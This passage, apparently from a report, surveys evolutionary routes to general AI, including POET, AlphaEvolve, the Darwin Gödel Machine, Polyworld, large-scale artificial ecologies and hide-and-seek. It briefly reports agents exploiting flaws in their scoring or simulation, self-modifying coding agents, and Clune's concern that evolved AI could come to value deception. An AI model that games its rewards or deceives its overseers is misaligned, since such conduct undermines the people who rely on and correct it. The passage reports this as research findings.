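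Clune also considered this path more dangerous than the manual one. Its purpose is to start a runaway process, and a researcher might find the right ingredients without realising it. People would probably understand the result less well than a machine they had built piece by piece. The evolved AI's values could be worse too, because hatred and deception may help an agent survive in a violently competitive world. If simulated animals can feel, evolving them could also cause a great deal of suffering. Clune published the plan anyway, reasoning that people would pursue this path if it was the fastest, and that society should know about the risks in advance.

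### POET, a program that invents its own obstacle courses

Clune's group had already taken a first step towards generated environments in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), which used a simulated two-legged robot that walks across a two-dimensional world. A network with about 2,800 weights controls its hips and knees. The robot earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or wasting effort, and loses 100 if it falls. A score of 230 at the end of the course counts as success.

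In POET the courses have genomes too. A course's genome is a short list of numbers that sets the height of the tree stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained agent, and then repeats four operations:

1. Train each agent on its own course, using evolution strategies with 512 noisy copies of its network per round.
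2. From time to time, mutate the courses. A course can reproduce once its agent scores 200 on it. Its offspring might have slightly wider gaps or higher stumps.
3. Filter the new courses. POET runs a copy of the parent course's agent on each one and rejects the course as too hard if the agent scores below 50, or as too easy if it scores above 300. It also favours courses unlike those it already has. When there are more than 20, the oldest drop out.
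4. Try agents on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The last operation often produced gains that nobody would have planned. In one run, the agent on the flat course learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then tested this agent on the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one and eventually scored 349. The crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training. About half of all attempts to replace a course's current agent succeeded.

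Wang and colleagues then tested whether POET's route to its solutions was necessary. They trained new agents directly on five hard courses that POET had invented and solved, with five attempts per course. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. Most of these agents had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, since they lost 100 points only if they fell. The team also tried a conventional curriculum, starting on flat ground and steadily making it more like the target course. With the same amount of training as POET had used, agents trained this way often solved the easier targets but fell short on the two harder levels.

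These comparisons favour POET because every target was a course that POET had already solved. There is no guarantee that POET will ever solve a particular course that an engineer has in mind. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in another test, which counted whatever courses POET invented and solved. With transfers between courses switched off, POET solved none at the hardest level, whereas the full version solved many.

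A run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Training involved up to 260 million walks (25,200 rounds × 20 courses × 512 copies) of at most 2,000 steps each. Running such small networks for that many steps takes no more than 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which one H100 performs in about three seconds. Most of the ten days must therefore have been spent simulating the robot and the ground, and running the software around them. When the brains are tiny, simulating the world can easily take more computation than running the brains, whereas Cotra expected the reverse for a simulation of evolution.

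POET could not have kept producing novelty forever, because its genome allows only five kinds of obstacle, each with a maximum size, and the robot's body never changes. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

### Whether the environment generator is as hard to build as general AI

Some critics think Clune's plan only moves the difficulty. To lead agents all the way to general intelligence, a generator would have to keep producing worlds that require new kinds of thought, and building one may be as hard as building general AI directly.

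Clune admitted to having no answer to the central question of what to reward the generator for. The most promising suggestion was to reward it for environments that meet two conditions. Agents that have learned earlier environments should learn the new one faster than beginners do, which would rule out worlds that are difficult in arbitrary ways. They should also still have something to learn there, which is the idea behind POET's filter.

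The generator also needs a way to describe worlds much richer than obstacle courses. Clune proposed using neural networks, which could in principle produce any environment. In an early test, such a network generated images for training a second network to read handwritten digits. The images were unrecognisable to people, yet the second network learned four times faster from them than from real digits. Clune conceded that the space of all possible environments might be too large to search.

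Clune's reply to the critics was partly a bet that finding general principles for making environments would be easier than writing a whole curriculum by hand. He also argued that the method has already worked once, on Earth. Earth's example is a good answer to the claim that only something intelligent could generate the right environments, since no intelligence guided evolution. It doesn't show that a generator can work with a practical amount of computing, or that Earth's success was typical. Clune expected good principles to reduce the computing needed by orders of magnitude, but had no estimate of how many.

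### AlphaEvolve and mutations written by language models

In POET, a mutation is a random change to a few numbers. Random changes to a computer program nearly always break it, so evolving long programs used to be very slow. A language model that has learned to write code can propose the kind of change a programmer might try. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the idea to Evolution through Large Models, a system that used language models as "intelligent mutation operators". Using language models this way reduces one kind of waste on Shulman and Bostrom's list, the lethal mutations that natural selection repeatedly weeds out.

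Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the most widely used system of this kind, from Google DeepMind. It works like this:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores any version of the first.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration, and gives them and their scores to a language model.
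3. The language model, a version of Google's Gemini, proposes edits to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database, which keeps good programs of different kinds as well as the best ones.

An earlier Google system, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals from a language model to evolve 10 to 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can evolve hundreds of lines. It also performs better with a stronger language model, which FunSearch did not. Because it needs so few candidates, it can use around 100 hours of computing to test each one.

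AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49, and for 56 years nobody found a better one that works for ordinary numbers and extends to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48, using complex numbers. It did this by evolving a program that searches for such methods, starting from a standard search by gradient descent. After 15 mutations, the program found new methods for 14 sizes of matrix. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

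Independent groups soon built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

AlphaEvolve still depends on people for the last part of what Clune wanted to automate. The user normally provides the evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes as the fitness function. Providing it can be hard work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months adjusting their goals and uncovering hidden constraints before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

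### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a user gives it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Clune also co-wrote, describes a system whose agents improve their own programs. The name refers to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests whether it helps.

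Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which gives the model its tools and organises its work. Only the surrounding code evolves. The run starts with one agent that can issue commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of all earlier working agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance. The parent studies the record of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. If the new agent can still edit programs, it joins the archive.

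Zhang and colleagues used two sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench consists of repairs to real Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. They also tested the first agent and the best evolved agent with different language models, and tested agents on the tasks they had not evolved on.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
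| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with the language model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The useful mutations let agents look at part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best. The archive mattered for the same reason as in POET. The line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench passed through two agents that did worse than their parents, and a search that always built on its latest version did less well. A version in which the first agent wrote all the changes also did less well, since the agent writing the changes never became a better programmer.

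Claude 3.7 Sonnet was newer than the model used during the run, but it did no better with the first agent's crude tools (19.0% against 20.0%). With the evolved tools it solved three times as many tasks, which suggests that evolution had found a better way to use an ability the language model already had. Zhang and colleagues accept that the language model limits what the system can achieve, and leave retraining it for future work. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the resulting agent matched the best open agent that people had designed by hand but did worse than the best commercial ones.

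The successors change how the search chooses parents or what the agents may rewrite. A high-scoring agent can have poor offspring, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). This measure is closer to biological fitness than a test score is. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure exactly would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's ideal machine. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure that produces new agents, in programming and other tasks. This brings it closer to Clune's learned learning algorithms. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) continues this work on coding agents.

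Most of these systems still score agents on tasks that people chose. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve alongside the agents, which would restore the part of Clune's plan that POET explored. Unlike the programs in the Digital Red Queen experiment, the agents also don't fight or obstruct one another.

### Evolution strategies in place of gradients

The systems above do not change the language model's weights, but other researchers have used evolution to change them. Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, which scores its answers and uses gradients to make good answers more likely. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, replaced the gradients with evolution strategies, the method that trained POET's walkers. They were the first to use it successfully on all the weights of models with billions of weights,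 although many researchers had assumed it would not work on networks of that size.

The 2026 experiments by Dailey and colleagues followed from this work. Both teams started with models that gradient descent had already trained, so evolution strategies are so far a possible substitute only for the last stage of training, not for the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Qiu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the dominant method for the last stage.

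### Evolutionary search around the leading models

The strongest AI systems of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, are language models that their developers train by gradient descent. They don't fully match either of Clune's paths. People designed the architecture and the training method, as on the manual path, but a fairly small number of building blocks was enough, and the networks learned the rest. Clune had allowed for this possibility and thought it would count in favour of learning as much as possible. The leading models did not need a generator of endless environments because they could learn from existing human writing. Clune had mentioned the internet only as a way to speed the generator up.

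Evolutionary search now helps to build and run these models. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the Gemini models that generate its mutations. According to Google DeepMind's May progress report, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system also proposed a circuit that Google has built into its next generation of AI chips, and in two days it found better rules for managing fast-access memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Any Google Cloud customer has been able to use it since July. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks.

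It can be hard to tell how much of a result comes from the search and how much from the language model's training. One customer, a laboratory at Old Dominion University, used AlphaEvolve to search for equations describing how death rates rise with age. After about 500 evaluations, AlphaEvolve found a formula that had been published in the 1990s. The laboratory says this happened without prior knowledge of that literature, but the formula was very probably in Gemini's training data.

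Customers also still decide what counts as an improvement. They supply the starting program and the evaluator, and AlphaEvolve returns candidate programs. JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, uses AlphaEvolve to search for ways to make its software faster. Its engineers write the tests, review the changes and decide what to release.

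## Simulated worlds where agents compete to survive

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine depend on people to decide what counts as an improvement. Some researchers in artificial life, a field that studies life by building versions of it in software, let agents evolve without a programmer scoring them, as in Hahm's proposal. They fill a simulated world with food and agents, and every action uses some of an agent's energy. An agent that runs out dies, while one that gathers enough can reproduce and pass on a slightly altered genome.

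Pichler and Cañamero (2007), in *An Evolving Ecosystems Approach to Generating Complex Agent Behaviour*, explain why competition to survive might work better than a score. A score that rewards only the final goal gives no guidance at first, because no agent in a random population comes near that goal. The programmer must also reward useful intermediate steps, and identifying them can be as hard as solving the task. In a world with limited food, the difficulty rises on its own. The first agents that can feed themselves multiply and use up the spare food, so their descendants have to forage more efficiently. In Pichler and Cañamero's world, an agent uses stored energy to produce each offspring, which then competes with it for food.

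The designer still has a lot of influence, because they have to set how much energy each action uses and each meal provides. Random agents may all starve before any of them breeds, so Pichler and Cañamero's program adds new random agents whenever the population falls below a minimum.

### Tierra and its parasites

In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, the agents were short programs that copied themselves within a computer's memory. They competed for space and processor time, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted mostly old programs and ones that made errors. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions, and random changes produced the rest. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the instructions for copying and ran those of neighbouring programs instead. Some later programs resisted the parasites, and others took over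 the parasites' processor time.

Nobody had planned any of this, but it did not lead towards intelligence. Yaeger (1994) pointed out in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* that Tierra's programs do nothing except reproduce. Shorter programs also take less time to copy, so simpler ones were often more likely to survive.

### Polyworld's agents and their energy budget

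Larry Yaeger, then at Apple, built Polyworld partly to explore artificial life as a path to AI. Its agents live on a flat plane with food and, in many runs, walls. The program draws the scene from each agent's position and feeds the agent's neural network one row of coloured pixels from that image, the agent's energy level and a random number. Seven output neurons control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the agent's view and the brightness of a patch on its front. Two agents reproduce if they overlap while both are trying to mate.

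The genome doesn't list the strength of each connection. It sets the number of groups of neurons, the size of each group, how densely the groups connect and how fast the connections learn. About 2,100 genes can describe a network of up to 185 neurons this way, whereas an earlier version, which listed every connection, needed 40,000 genes for 200 neurons. Connections start with random strengths and change throughout the agent's life:

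new strength = old strength + η(a − 0.5)(b − 0.5)

Here a and b are the activities of the two connected neurons, which range from 0 to 1, and η is the learning rate. The connection gets stronger when both neurons are active or both are quiet, and weaker when only one is active. Offspring inherit the layout and the learning rates, but not what their parents learned.

Living uses energy at every step:

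energy spent = strength × (actions + neurons and connections + a fixed amount)

A strong agent does more damage in a fight but uses more energy for everything it does, including thinking. A bigger network also uses more energy. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), for example, reports experiments on the effect of similar energy demands.

Several successful populations hardly needed a brain. In a world whose opposite edges joined up, Yaeger's "frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, constantly trying to eat and mate, and met enough food and partners to survive and reproduce. "Indolent cannibals" stayed beside their parents and offspring, mating with, killing and eating one another. They were most common when newborns received energy without their parents losing any. Once Yaeger took that energy from the parents, the cannibals appeared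 only occasionally, near corners. They had exploited a flaw in the rules, much as agents bred for a high score exploit flaws in the scoring.

Other agents ran from attackers, fought back, or slowed to graze when they reached food. In the last run that Yaeger described, some sought out food and circled it while they ate, and some followed other agents in small swarms. Yaeger judged them at best equal to the simplest animals.

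These early runs also used some scoring. Until a population could sustain itself, Polyworld could breed from agents that had scored well for eating, mating, moving and living long. Some populations never got past this stage.

### Selection against drift

Complexity can increase even if selection doesn't favour it. Life started out simple, so random change could only make it more complex. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this drift was enough to explain why complexity grew in the fossil record. Nobody can test this by rerunning the history of life without natural selection, but Yaeger could run Polyworld without it.

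Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, measured the complexity of each agent's neural activity as

C = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | the other neurons)

H(X) is the variety in the activity of the whole network, in bits. Each term in the sum is the part of one neuron's activity that cannot be predicted from the others. Suppose a network has three neurons, each active half the time. If they fire independently, C is 3 − 3 = 0. If they always fire together, C is 1 − 0 = 1. If the first two are independent and the third fires only when exactly one of them does, C is 2 − 0 = 2. C is therefore high when neurons do different things but depend on one another.

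The team did ten normal runs of Polyworld, each lasting 30,000 steps (about 400 generations), and recorded every birth and death. They then repeated each run from the same starting point without selection. Whenever an agent had died in the original run, the program killed one at random, and whenever two had mated, it bred a random pair. Both versions had the same number of births and deaths and comparable amounts of mutation, but in the repeats an agent's behaviour made no difference to its survival.

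At first, complexity grew faster in the runs with selection than in those with only random drift. The founders had nearly the smallest brains the genome allowed and could not sustain their numbers, so they had to improve or die out. Growth under selection was levelling off by about step 4,000, roughly 50 generations in. Complexity under drift caught up at about step 7,000 and finished higher, averaging about 0.33 compared with about 0.275 under selection. Three of the ten runs with selection made another jump after step 20,000, to about the level of drift, while the other seven stayed roughly where they were.

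Yaeger and colleagues say the halt came because the agents had become "good enough", after which most mutations were harmful and selection removed them. The agents' behaviour supports this. *How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) describes a world with 80% of its food at one end and 20% at the other. By step 4,000 most of the agents lived on the two food patches in about those proportions, and this hardly changed after step 7,000. In such a simple world, an agent that stays on a food patch and keeps trying to eat and mate has little left to learn.

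The experiment also rules out two other explanations. A penalty for extra neurons and connections was not holding the agents back, because Yaeger had switched it off in these runs. The genome had not reached its limit either, because agents with the same kind of genome reached a complexity of about 0.9 when the team bred them for complexity itself. But those agents mostly spun in tight circles and ignored food, so a high score on this measure is not evidence of intelligence.

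### The Harvard experiments with 60,000 agents

Polyworld's runs had a few hundred agents at most. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, October 2025), from a group based mainly at Harvard, tested whether much larger worlds would produce more complex behavior. It used square grids with 64 to 1,024 cells on each side, and the populations grew to more than 60,000 agents.

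Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material from which they build offspring. Total biomass never changes, and energy slowly grows on any biomass lying around. Every agent can sense its own condition and the resources in its cell. Some also have a compass, and some can see the 7-by-7 block of cells around them. Agents can rest, turn, step forward, eat, reproduce and, in some runs, attack, which kills everything in the nine cells in front of them. Each agent's network has roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights. It has no memory and doesn't learn, so behaviour changes only when offspring inherit mutated weights.

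On a map with sea on one side and a beach on the other, agents without a compass wandered onto land, couldn't find their way back and died there, which removed biomass from the sea. In one run on a 256-by-256 grid, the sea eventually held too little biomass to support any agents, and the last one died after about 185,000 steps. Agents with a compass usually evolved a solution that Bejjani and colleagues call "mining", in which they walked inland, ate the remains of earlier agents and returned to the water.

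The team ran four populations of each kind at each size, for up to two million steps. The last two columns come from an all-ocean map, where agents could attack.

| Grid | Agents at the start | Mined, with compass | Died out, with compass | Died out, no compass | Average ocean population, with sight | Average ocean population, without sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | not reported | not reported |
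| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1,092 | 848 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4,213 | 2,473 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 16,345 | 7,323 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 63,198 | 22,788 |

Sight raised the average population more in larger worlds, by about 30% on the 128-by-128 grid and by nearly 180% on the largest. Sighted agents moved less, ate more and attacked less often than blind agents. On every grid, sighted agents killed in about three-quarters of their attacks, compared with about a quarter for blind agents on the largest grid.

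Bejjani and colleagues report that some behaviours appeared only in sufficiently large worlds, but their results mostly show that large worlds made the behaviours more reliable. Agents with a compass learned to mine in half the runs even on the smallest grid. Mining without a compass fits their claim better. It appeared in only one of the runs in the table, on the largest grid, although it also appeared in a separate run on a 256-by-256 grid that started with extra agents. Agents with very small networks (a single layer of 32 neurons) died out in every run on the 256-by-256 grid but mined consistently on the 512-by-512 grid.

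The group also tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared 4 large worlds with 16 medium and 64 small ones, keeping the total area and number of starting agents the same. When agents had a compass, mining appeared in all the large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but many of the small worlds died out. A large world clearly doesn't behave like an average of small ones, but the reason could be fairly ordinary. A world with sixteen times the area holds about sixteen times as many agents, any of which might have the useful mutation, and a single success can spread to places where the other agents have died.

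### The ecosystem path to general AI

Yaeger had long argued for evolving machine intelligence inside an ecology, partly because "intelligence only makes sense in context" and partly because researchers could evolve simple intelligences first and work up from there (*Evolution Selects For and Against Complexity*, 2007). *The Ecosystem Path to General AI* (Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea into a proposal to build ecosystem simulators, starting with simple ones. Natural intelligence evolved in an ecosystem where predators, prey, rivals, partners and difficult terrain all made it useful, and the simulators would create the same pressure.

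The Ecotwin simulator gives each animal three networks. A reflex network can force or block an action. A "happiness" network turns what the animal senses into a single number, and a policy network chooses actions. While the animal lives, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy network, using the change in happiness from one step to the next as the reward. The other two networks change only through evolution, so selection can shape what an animal learns to seek.

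Strannegård and colleagues report three studies:

- With grass, deer and wolves, the populations rose and fell in turn. More grass led to more deer, then to more wolves, and the declines followed in the same order. Ecologists know this pattern well from nature.
- Copepods, which are tiny crustaceans, rose to the surface at night to feed and sank into darker water by day, when predators could see them. Real copepods do the same.
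- Goats lived among good grass, bad grass and deadly grass. A gene for a reflex against eating the deadly grass spread until it dominated the population. A gene against the merely bad grass did no better than one with no effect, since goats could learn to avoid that grass for themselves.

The goats are the most informative of these for anyone designing evolved agents. An animal can't learn from a mistake that kills it, so evolution has to supply the knowledge to avoid such mistakes, and the animal can learn the rest.

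None of the studies shows intelligence increasing over the generations. Strannegård and colleagues trained the policy networks by reinforcement learning before turning on reproduction. The copepods' happiness depended partly on the light level, which gave them a direct reason to move up and down. In the wolf study, each animal had some probability of giving birth, so a better hunter had more offspring only by living longer. The simulations reproduced familiar patterns from nature, which is a reasonable test of an ecosystem simulator but little evidence about whether such a simulator leads to general AI.

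Abrantes and colleagues suggest a way to use such comparisons. Like Moravec, they start from the fact that separate species have evolved similar abilities. If artificial agents faced the same problems as animals, they might evolve the same solutions, including animals' mental abilities. Researchers would evolve agents in a simplified world, compare their behaviour with that of real animals, and treat any difference as a clue to what the simulation lacks, such as a sufficiently complex body or brain.

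### Why the agents stay simple

The most capable of these agents can find food, hunt, escape, follow one another and make a round trip inland. That is a real achievement for a process nobody steered, but it is far from general intelligence. The Harvard agents can't remember what they saw a moment ago. Defenders of the approach say it still needs larger scale, better genomes and richer worlds.

Yaeger put the case for scale in 1994 as "more, bigger, and longer", and imagined a million agents with a million neurons each, evolving for a million generations. Yaeger thought this might produce several new species of "computational lab rats" every week. If a life lasts 500 steps and each neuron has 200 connections, as in the largest Polyworld networks, the brains would take

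10⁶ agents × 10⁶ generations × 500 steps × 4 × 10⁸ FLOP per step = 2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of the computing xAI used to train Grok 4, although it excludes the computing needed for learning and for simulating the world. Running the agents' brains is therefore no longer the obstacle it was in 1994.

The Harvard experiments increased the population about two-hundredfold, but their networks were about as small as Polyworld's, so they didn't test Yaeger's prediction. In their largest ocean runs, all the agents' networks together needed only about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which an H100 can perform in five seconds, but each run took about twelve hours. As with POET, nearly all of that time went to simulating the world and running the software. Memory is another constraint because every agent has its own weights, and the largest runs already filled about 60 gigabytes.

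Longer runs may also help. Polyworld's lasted only about 400 generations, and the three late jumps suggest that more jumps would have followed with more time. They also suggest that improvements become rare once a population can sustain itself.

The design of the genome limits what can evolve. The Harvard agents could never evolve a memory or a larger network, because mutation changed only the weights. Widening their view from 7-by-7 to 9-by-9 cells brought almost no benefit, and Bejjani and colleagues suggest that agents without memory could rarely use the extra information. Yaeger thought one of the most promising improvements would be a genome that directs how a brain grows, as in animals. Polyworld provides some support for this, since foraging and following appeared only after Yaeger replaced the earlier wiring scheme. But Yaeger was also changing other parts of the program during that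 period, so the new wiring may not have been the only cause.

A larger network doesn't help by itself. On the 256-by-256 grid, half of the Harvard populations with the largest networks died out, while those with medium-sized networks survived. Bejjani and colleagues think a larger network takes longer to improve because there are more possibilities to search. On the 512-by-512 grid, which supports more agents, the populations with the largest networks all survived.

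Richer worlds address the cause of Polyworld's halt most directly. Yaeger and colleagues expect that more kinds of niche and more ways to interact would push neural complexity up, although Yaeger called this conjecture. Experiments elsewhere point the same way:

- Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, evolved simple brains to cross a maze quickly, and found that fitter agents needed a higher minimum of complexity.
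- In *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, the complexity of evolved networks depended on what selection demanded of them, rather than on their size.
- Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, evolved the bodies of virtual creatures. When complexity had a cost, complex surroundings produced more complex bodies than a simple one did.

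Joshi and colleagues, like Auerbach and Bongard, selected their agents for how well they moved, so these results don't show what survival alone would favour. They do suggest that brains grow only as far as their problems require. A world that leads to general intelligence would therefore need to supply new problems endlessly, as Clune wanted an environment generator to do, unless the agents provide them for one another.

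Strannegård and colleagues, and Abrantes and colleagues, both rely on rival agents to push intelligence upward. But Polyworld's agents could already attack, kill and eat one another, and their complexity still levelled off. Rivals push intelligence upward only when beating them takes a better brain. That is easier to arrange in a staged contest such as hide-and-seek than in a world where an agent can survive by standing on a patch of food.

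## Does competition make agents more capable? Hide-and-seek and Core War

An agent that has solved a fixed task can learn nothing more from it. Competing against a rival that keeps improving gets harder over time, so competing agents could in principle go on learning without anyone designing new tasks. This is why so many proposals for evolving general AI rely on competition, either through coevolution, in which each agent's fitness depends on other agents that are also evolving, or through self-play.

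Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and the video game Dota 2. But as Clune pointed out, a program that only plays Go learns nothing else.

### Karl Sims's creatures and the cube

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved creatures that fought over a cube. Each had a body of jointed blocks and a network of simple neurons to move it, and its genome described both. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube, in a simulated world with gravity and friction. After eight seconds, the program measured how far each was from the cube and calculated

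f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

where f₁ is a creature's fitness, d₁ is its distance from the cube and d₂ is its opponent's. If a creature finishes one unit away and its opponent three, they score 1.5 and 0.5. A creature therefore gains both by reaching the cube and by keeping its opponent away from it.

A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived to reproduce. If every creature had fought every other, each generation would have taken 44,850 contests. Sims had them all fight the previous generation's champion instead, which took only 299 contests. Most runs used two species, which fought each other but bred separately.

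Some runs became the arms race Sims had hoped for. Creatures reached the cube by crawling, rolling, stretching out an arm or falling on top of it. Their rivals then evolved to push them away, cover the cube, or knock it aside and follow it. Some of these responses failed within a few generations because the first species changed its strategy slightly, but others forced it to evolve a new strategy. In other runs, one species succeeded early and the other never evolved an effective response.

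Sims had no overall measure of progress and judged the runs by how interesting they looked. Most creatures did the same thing whatever their opponent did, and only a few used light sensors to follow the cube. Sims suspected that with just one or two species, a population could adapt over the generations more easily than a single creature could become adaptable. He also suspected that a creature facing many kinds of opponent would need to be more flexible. When the best creatures from all the runs competed, the winner whisked the cube aside very quickly with one arm and caught it with the other. It narrowly beat an arm that could track the cube.

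### Hide-and-seek

A well-known later experiment used competition without evolution. In the OpenAI study *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had teams of one to three hiders play against teams of one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps.

Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders gained a point at each step if they were all out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. They earned nothing for touching boxes or ramps, but they learned to use both:

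| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders | Lock boxes together, or against walls, to make a shelter |
| 100 million | Seekers | Move a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before building |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
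| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

Each strategy removed the other team's advantage and gave that team something new to learn. Baker and colleagues had expected the race to end when the hiders locked away the ramps, but the seekers then learned to ride boxes. They could do this only because a flaw in the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. Like Polyworld's cannibals, the agents were very good at exploiting such flaws.

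In hide-and-seek, competition gave the agents problems to learn from, and gradient-based reinforcement learning improved them by adjusting the 1.6 million weights of the network they all used. The agents had no genomes and did not reproduce or die.

Competition also helped only when the training setup let the agents learn from it. During training, a second network, which normally saw the whole world, estimated how well each game was going. When Baker and colleagues let it see only what the agent saw, the agents never got past using ramps, given the same amount of computing. Training also failed to converge when each update used a quarter of the usual experience or less.

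Agents also learned much less from the same competition in a simpler, less varied world, which fits the evidence from Polyworld. With randomly placed walls, they went through all six stages. Without walls they reached four, and when the team also fixed the boxes, the starting positions and the number of players, they reached only two.

Competition did save the designers from having to specify what was worth learning, because opponents gave the hide-and-seek agents a reason to use boxes and ramps. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents with a reward for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. These agents moved boxes a lot when the reward counted only the boxes' positions, but much less when it counted everything an agent could observe. The designers therefore had to choose which features the reward counted to get agents that moved boxes a lot.

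The agents also found strategies that the designers had not thought of. In one variant, seekers collected food and hiders had to protect it. The designers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, and trapped them there with boxes.

Baker and colleagues accept that hide-and-seek in this world probably has no further stages. *Neuroevolution in Games* (2014) similarly suggests that the arms race in older predator-prey experiments may have stalled because the game left no room for better strategies.

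### How an arms race goes wrong

Competition can also go nowhere in a game that has plenty of room for improvement. One reason is that strategies may beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a large population plays that game, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and that strategies spread according to their average score:

new share = old share × (1 + average score)

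At the start, 60% of the population plays rock, 30% paper and 10% scissors. Paper beats the 60% and loses to the 10%, so its average score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and its share grows to 30% × 1.5 = 45%. Rock scores 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 and shrinks to 48%. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 4 | 4% | 81% | 15% |
| 9 | 2% | 1% | 97% |
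| 15 | 66% | under 0.001% | 34% |

Selection favours whichever move is doing well at the time, but after 15 rounds most of the population is playing rock again and nobody has become better at the game. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) warns that a cycle like this can look like real competition while the population explores nothing new. Playing paper scored 0.5 at the start but would score −0.96 in round 9. Paper also becomes so rare that a population of ordinary size would lose it altogether, and rock would then win until a mutation brought paper back.

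Biologists have found similar cycles in side-blotched lizards. According to *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), such cycles are hard to eliminate from games with many strategies, and can be useful because they stop a population from settling on a single strategy too early.

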